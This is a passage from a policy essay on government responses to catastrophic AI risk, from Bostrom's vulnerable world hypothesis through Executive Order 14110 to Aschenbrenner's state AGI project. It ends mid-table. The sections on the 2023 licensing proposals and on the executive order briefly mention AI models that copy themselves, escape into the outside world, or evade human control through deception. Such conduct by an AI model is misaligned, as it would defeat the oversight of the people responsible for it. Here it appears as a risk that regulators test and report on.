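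### Vulnerable worlds and preventive control

All the teams in these models would prefer to avoid a disaster, but some people would not, and technology may one day give them the means to cause one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks how much control states would need in that case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

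Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and no government could collect all the glass and metal. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but they would be enough to destroy many cities. Nuclear weapons turned out to be difficult to make, which he regards as luck.

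The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the gravest crimes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

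He divides vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have reasons to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Global governance |
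| 2b | Many people have reasons to do slight damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before going ahead |

An AI race belongs mainly to Type 2a. Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on Teller's worry. If calculations had left a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and settling the question would have taken ten more years, the American government might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would not wait. The disaster would have been unintended, but its cause would have been a failure to coordinate rather than bad luck. Loss of control over AI would be a Type 0 disaster only if a united and careful world would have made the same mistake. An AI model that let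 almost anyone design a pandemic pathogen would be a Type 1 vulnerability once its weights were public.

Bostrom considers giving up dangerous technology and changing people's motives, but he expects limited help from either. He thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies a single such person could cause the destruction. That leaves preventive policing, which means catching people before they act, and global governance.

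To show how far policing might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software watches the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Narrower measures, such as background checks for laboratory staff and a rule that only a few closely monitored suppliers may make DNA to order, would protect against some dangers.

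The obvious objection to such surveillance is that it could enable tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that it would help despots suppress rebellion and could let a majority impose its opinions on everybody else. If the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because no other country would remain to show that a better system was possible. A permanent tyranny could itself count as the kind of catastrophe that the surveillance is supposed to prevent.

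Bostrom replies that his argument supports only a narrow power, the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. He also argues that it may be too late to build this capacity after someone discovers a black ball, because a surveillance system takes years to set up and a dangerous discovery could spread in days or hours. States might therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

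The point about timing is strong, but the promise of narrow use is much weaker. Cameras that can identify a bomb-maker can also identify a dissident, and the people who run the system will decide whom to look for. Emergency powers are easier to defend if their tools have few other uses. The power to shut down a data centre, for instance, gives a government less control over its citizens than a camera around every neck. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

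Even perfect domestic policing would do little about a race between states. Bostrom notes that such policing might make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax and conscript their people effectively. He also says his hypothesis allows for a single superpower to provide the necessary global governance, if it were dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else. This brings the risk rationale close to the advantage rationale, because a government could cite the danger of a race as its reason for trying to win one. In the race models, teams cut safety because they are trying to win.

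### Which technologies states treat as strategic

Bostrom's argument concerns what states would need to do to survive, but states may act for different reasons. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe propose a theory of when governments should call a resource or technology strategic. The label brings money and high-level attention, so people often use it to promote their own projects. Ding and Dafoe would reserve it for assets with important "rivalrous externalities", meaning costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the decision-maker and affect a country's position relative to its rivals. Firms and military organisations, left to themselves, will not take proper account of these effects, which gives the state a reason to step in.

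The theory distinguishes three logics, all of which can apply to AI. The cumulative logic concerns advantages that build on themselves, as when a developer's early lead brings in the money and experience to build its next model. The infrastructure logic concerns technologies whose benefits spread through the economy and the armed forces, so that the supplier collects only a small part of them. The dependency logic applies when a country relies on foreign suppliers that might cut it off. Advanced chips are a clear example, and in 2022 the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and tightened restrictions on chip exports to China.

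Ding and Dafoe's theory mostly concerns the advantage rationale. A method for keeping AI under human control would protect every country, so its benefits would be large but hardly rivalrous. It would therefore not be a strategic asset by their test, even though the public-good argument gives governments a reason to pay for it. If governments think this way, they will tend to fund chips and computing power ahead of safety research. Ding and Dafoe accept that their framework cannot settle disputes about which assets are strategic, and those disputes are likely to be hardest for a technology with as many uses as AI.

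### The danger of race rhetoric

Describing AI as a contest between nations may help to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race. China had recently announced its ambition to lead the world in AI, and companies were competing for a small pool of researchers. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe the development of AI.

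The formal models suggest how talk could have these effects. It can increase enmity by persuading a follower that a rival's victory would be unbearable. It can make a race seem more decisive than it is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add needless risk. It can also exaggerate a rival's strength, as Khrushchev's boasts did.

Expectations matter even more when developers can adjust their speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. They race if the danger is low, but at intermediate levels of danger the stable outcome can be either that both race or that both slow down to let safety research catch up. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so leaders who keep insisting that a race is inevitable could help cause one. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard,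 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. This is a reason to doubt that the 2013 result in favour of ignorance applies when firms can cooperate.

Race rhetoric can also serve as an argument against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety rules, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. If that is true, almost any rule that slows an American company looks dangerous. But the race models imply that speed also has a downside. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

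The critique is limited because a race may be real whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves say that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy, and a government that ignored a close and hostile rival could be making a serious mistake. The choice of words still matters. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, though they accept that military uses could produce one. In a mainly commercial contest, the runner-up still gets many of the benefits. This corresponds to low enmity in the 2013 model and would leave the leader more room to take precautions.

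## From military competition to extinction warnings, 2017 to 2023

American policymakers first justified state involvement in AI as a way to keep an advantage over other countries. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a year later Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and national defence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, was mostly about the danger that the United States would fall behind.

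### The security commission's report

NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* started from the convictions that AI would give enormous power to the countries and companies that used it, and that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It recommended that the government run a national technology strategy from the White House, train its own AI specialists, and have the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025. It also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making.

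The commissioners also wanted federal spending on AI research outside defence to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $2 billion in 2022. Defense One (2021) reported that they also requested at least $8 billion a year for military research. According to VentureBeat, they described an initial $40 billion as a "modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions eventually.

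In January 2021, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) argued that the state had to do more because even large technology firms could not match China's resources. It said that most progress should stay with companies and universities, but that the country needed a "hybrid approach" combining public and private efforts. The third premise of the risk rationale also claims that private effort will fall short, but in precaution rather than investment.

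The commissioners did consider one kind of catastrophe, a war nobody intended. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts. According to Just Security, the causes it gave included system failures, unexpected interactions between opposing systems, and fighting too fast to leave time for de-escalation. The commissioners recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they would still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own.

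But the commissioners opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* attributes this partly to their belief that Russia and China could not be trusted to follow ethical standards. They also thought holding back was more dangerous, writing that facing an AI-equipped enemy without AI would be "an invitation to disaster".

Loss of control hardly features in the commission's reasoning. In its draft, the commission put breakthroughs in more general AI "decades away" and urged the United States to keep working towards them. The commissioners asked for research and testing to make systems reliable, mainly because they thought commanders would not use AI they could not trust. Safety in this sense helps a country adopt AI faster, but it gives no reason to hold back a system that works well enough to use and might become dangerous later.

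Congress followed the advice on chips more closely than the advice on research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories, but in May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for $32 billion a year for AI research. The Biden administration followed the nuclear recommendation more closely, promising in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep humans in charge of launch decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle.

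### The chip controls of October 2022

The commission had recommended export controls on chip-making equipment, coordinated with allies. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went further and restricted China's access to advanced chips as well as to the machines that make them. The rules also covered some foreign-made chips produced with American technology and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese plants without a licence. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants making the most advanced chips faced a "presumption of denial".

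The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the official justification in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Officials said that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. The only catastrophic risks they raised came from what the Chinese state might do deliberately, and they did not mention accidents or loss of control.

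Officials also wanted a lead for its own sake. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Commerce Department linked the rules to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that he wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In 18 months, officials had gone from the commission's target to seeking a larger lead.

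Chip controls can also serve the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, because a country without enough chips cannot train the most capable models. In the 2013 race model, a larger lead lets the leader take more care if the follower does not become more hostile. But American officials never promised to spend the extra time on safety, and Chinese leaders had good reason to see the rules as hostile. The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2025.

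### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

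The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bases much of its argument on the race dynamic. It describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control, and says that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions for everyone. Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the institute, later said that many company leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but could not stop alone. If he was right, the companies, like the teams in the race models, would all have gained from a rule that bound everyone.

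The letter did not explain how to enforce a pause. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories wanted it to be "verifiable" but did not say how to verify it. The pause's scope was also unclear, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used for GPT-4, so other developers could not easily tell whether their next models would be "more powerful". Because the pause would have limited only large training runs, companies could have spent the six months buying chips and improving their methods, then started training their next models as soon as it ended.

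They also made more practical, longer-term proposals: regulators dedicated to AI, government tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. No government imposed the moratorium, and no leading developer agreed to the pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In a September 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

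On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

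The sentence did not mention governments, but its comparison to nuclear weapons and pandemics implied a role for them, since states have long taken the lead in dealing with both. Unlike the commission's warnings, it named humanity as the potential victim rather than any one country, which gave it a wide audience. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual policy speech that September. The sentence shows that many experts and executives took the risk seriously, but it gives no reason to think they were right.

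### Proposals for licensing

At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman had already proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the rules. He also wanted safety standards, with tests of whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping into the outside world, and audits by independent experts. He said the rules should not burden small companies or developers of weaker open models.

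Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted rules for risky uses of AI instead and thought existing agencies could enforce them. The disagreement is about where the danger comes from. Rules for uses make sense if a model is harmless until somebody applies it badly, for example in hiring or medicine, but they work poorly against a model that anyone could use to design a weapon, or one that acts against its developer before its release.

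A week after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect large projects and limit their deployment. The proposal was weaker than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 because companies would still own the dangerous technology.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* made the most detailed case for licensing. Markus Anderljung wrote it with more than 20 others, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, because users find ways around its safeguards. And a model can spread quickly once somebody publishes or steals it.

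Under their scheme, experts from government, industry and universities would develop safety standards and keep revising them. The proposed standards included assessing risks before release, letting outsiders check the results, and monitoring a model afterwards. Developers would register with the government and report on their training runs, their tests and the safety of their models, so that officials could anticipate developments. A regulator could then enforce the standards with fines, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

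Licensing requires the state to know more than registration does. Officials only need to read the reports they receive under registration, but before granting a licence they have to decide that a model is safe enough, and nobody in 2023 had a reliable way to do that. Anderljung and his co-authors also accepted that licences could slow innovation and concentrate the industry, and that companies might capture the regulator. They therefore treated licensing as something governments might need and recommended gaining experience with the milder measures first.

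In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative framework that included a licensing body, but Congress never created one. The executive branch adopted the reporting part of the framework within weeks.

### Britain's institute and the Bletchley Declaration

Britain acted sooner, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It was modelled on the taskforce that had bought the country's Covid vaccines. Its purpose was at first largely economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in large AI models and to adopt them widely, as part of a plan to become a "science and technology superpower" by 2030.

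After the warnings that spring, the taskforce became mainly a safety body. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to run it. Hogarth was an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He hired researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

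In 2021 the American commission had presented reliability as a way to adopt AI faster, but Britain now had a public team, UK AISI, whose main task was to find out whether frontier models were dangerous. This was public funding more than regulation, because UK AISI had no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. The government could set it up quickly because it needed no new law, but it depended on companies for access, and they could ignore findings they disliked. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and it still tests frontier models.

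On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The declaration mentioned both misuse and loss of control. The governments agreed to study the risks together and develop policies for them, but took on no binding duties.

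China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration is perhaps the best evidence that concern about catastrophic risk could bring rivals together in a way that the pursuit of national advantage could not. But the declaration was easy to sign because it required nothing of its signatories. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the annual *International AI Safety Report*.

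The summits continued, but by the Paris meeting of February 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, as a Brookings article observed. The article approved of this for the time being because other dangers seemed more urgent, but said governments would eventually need measures against more general AI systems.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Its strongest provisions required the companies building the largest models to give the government information. The order also covered civil rights, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI.

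A president cannot create such a duty without a legal basis, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The White House therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The parts still in force give the president three main kinds of power.

- Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers and control how scarce materials are allocated, where national defence requires it.
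- Title III lets it expand production through loans, purchases and other financial help.
- Title VII contains supporting powers, including the power to demand information from companies about the industrial base. It also gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate under an agreement that the government has approved.

The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The law defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used Title I to secure medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

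Biden's order used only the power to demand information. Anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The order did not tell companies whom to supply, as Title I would have allowed in some circumstances, or require them to get a licence. It was regulation as defined earlier, though the law it relied on also allows much more direct control.

| Who had to report | Interim threshold | What they had to report |
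|---|---|---|
| Developers of large general models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Current and planned training, security measures, who held the weights, and results of safety tests |
| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Owners of very large computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast connections | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

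In the "red-team" safety tests, people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Until official testing guidance was ready, companies had to report results on whether a model could help people outside governments obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The order's definition of a dangerous model also included one that could evade human control through deception. An American presidential order now covered loss of control, which the commission of 2021 had barely discussed.

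An "operation" here is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers commonly estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, then multiplying the result by six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold was roughly 300 times higher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

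A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer with 25,000 such chips would do 10^19 useful operations a second and need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. At $2 an hour for each chip, the computing would cost roughly $140 million. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of these chips, enough to train such a model in about a month.

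So the order probably applied to no existing model when Biden signed it. It was meant for the next generation of models, and it covered companies planning such a model as well as those that had finished one. *Frontier AI Regulation* had given the same figure, 10^26, as an example threshold.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's dangerous abilities. But it is a poor measure of danger. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computing, and a model can also improve by using more computing on each answer after training. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore argued in 2024 that regulators should use computing thresholds only to pick out models for closer examination. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory,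 argued the same year that the link between computing and risk was too uncertain and changeable to justify the thresholds governments had chosen. Heim and Koessler have the better argument when the threshold triggers a duty to report, which places little burden on a harmless company, but Hooker's objection would be serious if the threshold decided which models were legal.

A more basic limitation was that the order gave officials no power to stop a release, even if a company reported that its model gave useful help with biological weapons. Disclosure might still have helped, since officials could have warned the company, prepared defences or asked Congress for new powers. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Act to make developers report. The reports were not public, so it is hard to know whether they changed any decision.

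Republican critics argued that a law about defence production should not be used to supervise software. In September 2024, Commerce officials proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, but the officials never completed it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. One of the first models known to have passed the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out a month later. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a similar threshold, one-tenth as high.

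### Did the companies want rules that protected them?

Many people doubted the motives behind the warnings. The economist George Stigler had argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, said that some large companies were promoting fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

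The suspicion was reasonable. A licence has costs that do not depend much on a company's size. A $5 million compliance bill would add under 4% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but it could use up a start-up's whole budget. Leading developers also had a reason to fear new competitors. In a memo that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers.

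Motives are particularly hard to judge when the rules concern open models. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a regulator worried about catastrophe would be most reluctant to license their release. A company that wanted to get rid of free competitors would propose the same rule, so the proposal itself is little evidence of why somebody supports it.

Defenders of the warnings point out that many of the people giving them had nothing to sell. Hinton had left his job, and Bengio was a university professor. Researchers had also worried about losing control of AI long before there was an industry to protect. A high threshold would also exempt small companies, as Altman had suggested. The threshold argument is fairly strong for 2023, when 10^26 operations cost far more than most companies could afford, but it would weaken as computing got cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the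 $140 million run would cost $35 million after four years, and a threshold that nobody updated would start to affect much smaller firms.

The companies' later lobbying is better evidence of what they wanted than anyone's stated intentions. They mostly lobbied against licences, which they would have been expected to keep asking for if they had mainly wanted to shut out competitors.

- In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had privately asked European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, including rules that might have classed its general-purpose systems as high-risk.
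- In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train. It contained no licence. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but the governor vetoed it.
- In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

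OpenAI said it opposed the California bill because such rules should be national, which fits its proposal for a federal agency. Altman's testimony in 2025 is much harder to reconcile with his request for licences two years earlier. He may have changed his mind about the danger or about the competition with China, or he may never have expected Congress to act. Whatever the reason, the evidence counts against the theory that companies used warnings of extinction to win a licensing system.

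It fits quite well with another form of capture, in which companies use their influence to keep rules weak. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of whom described companies shaping which issues governments considered. The experts worried mainly that this would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common the problem is. But a company can benefit from appearing to welcome regulation while opposing each specific proposal, and the record up to 2025 is consistent with that.

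Commercial interests are at least as visible in the advantage rationale as in the extinction warnings. The security commission included senior people from several of the largest cloud-computing companies, and it recommended that the government pay for national computing infrastructure and buy more commercial AI. Those interests do not refute the commission's view of China, just as Altman's do not refute the claim that AI is dangerous. To be consistent, critics who dismiss the extinction warnings because companies could profit from them would also have to dismiss the warnings about losing to China.

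The other common accusation was that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors responded within days that the letter's signatories were worrying about imaginary future minds and ignoring exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also wanted regulation, but of companies' current practices.

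The worry is plausible because governments have limited time. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The result applies to public opinion, however, and a minister setting a summit's agenda has to leave something out. The Bletchley summit focused on frontier risks at the expense of other subjects, whereas Biden's order covered discrimination and fraud as well as biological weapons.

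## Proposals for a state project to build AGI, 2024 and 2025

The licensing schemes of 2023 would have left AI development to private companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than humans, published a book-length series of essays predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). Five months later a congressional commission recommended starting one. Other writers then proposed ways to make such a project safe, or argued against having one.

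### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument for a state project starts from the speed of AI progress. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grew about threefold a year, and that better methods roughly tripled its effect each year. Together, these trends give about a tenfold gain a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. A gain of at least that size had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4, in 2023), and he expected a similar jump by 2027. He thought millions of copies of an AGI could then do AI research and might soon produce superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans.

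He then argued that superintelligence would decide wars. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of the essays (2024), he thought it would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still in the race.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI companies judged their security by the standards of ordinary start-ups and could barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. He argued that spies could steal models' weights and the methods that make training efficient. In another chapter, *The Project*, he concluded that only the state could provide enough protection, by vetting and monitoring researchers, moving them into secure rooms and guarding the data centres.

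He also thought that no chief executive should command the world's most powerful weapon, since they might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. Finally, he doubted that companies would handle safety well. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, they would have to decide at short notice whether an ambiguous warning sign justified a three-month delay, with competitors close behind.

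The project Aschenbrenner imagined would not require legal nationalization. The companies might "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The United States and its allies would win the race and then stop other countries from building dangerous systems. Private firms would later develop civilian uses, just as Boeing drew on its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, but also called it the only sane option.

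| Step | Rationale | Does it hold if the country has no rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could arrive by 2027, with superintelligence soon after | Neither by itself | Yes |
| Superintelligence decides wars | Advantage | No |
| A rival can steal models from companies | Mostly advantage | Only for theft by criminals and terrorists |
| No chief executive should hold such power | Risk | Yes |
| Companies will not take enough care | Risk | Partly, because they still compete with each other |
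| The government must therefore run a project | Both | Doubtful |

Aschenbrenner thought the danger of theft was almost enough on its own to require a project. Theft is partly a safety problem, because a careful developer's precautions are useless if a careless thief runs the same model. But this step in his argument depends mostly on there being a powerful rival. The two steps that rest on risk support some state involvement, but not clearly a project. In *Situational Awareness* he allowed that regulation might suit a world in which AI developed more slowly, and a country without rivals could slow its companies down. His reason for preferring a project to regulation is therefore the race with rival countries.

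So far, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been more accurate than his political ones. In August 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked his essays in May 2026 and found that most of the forecasts it examined about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. The companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a state AGI project. Some of the forecast dates are 2028 or later, so the political forecast could still come true.

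The claim about theft also has some support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's research into how to set up and protect a state project, describes the leading American labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. Perrigo wrote in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House. But a state project would still depend on vulnerable supply chains.

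Theft also explains only part of China's progress. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that American companies were vulnerable to hacking and disloyal staff, but that Chinese engineers were also innovative and basing policy on theft alone would be a mistake. If she is right, even a perfectly secure project would slow China less than Aschenbrenner hoped. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a developer can keep weights in one secure place, whereas techniques are spread among the people who use them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* compares the task to maintaining secrecy at Los Alamos, which Soviet spies infiltrated, and warns that protecting weights from foreign states would take unprecedented security.

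### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, put an AGI programme at the top of its annual recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

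The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act.

The commission proposed both measures so that the United States would get AGI first. Neither deals with loss of control, misuse or even the theft that worried Aschenbrenner. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme. If China were not trying to build AGI, there would be much less reason to hurry.

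The recommendation was also less like the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. It combined public funding with some control over suppliers, but did not mention a state laboratory or a transfer of ownership. The companies would have kept their models and profits, and the state would have paid much of the cost of a project without gaining the authority over safety that Aschenbrenner thought was one of its main benefits. Congress has not created the programme.

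### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast in August 2024. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which made most AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. American policymakers also tended to attribute the country's lead to competition, and a government that bought out the competitors might lose that lead.

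Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalization instead, with the government gradually taking more control as its security worries grew. They did not recommend this. They listed 13 groups of policy levers, most of them running from mild to drastic. A selection shows the range:

| Area | Weaker levers | Stronger levers | Strongest levers |
|---|---|---|---|
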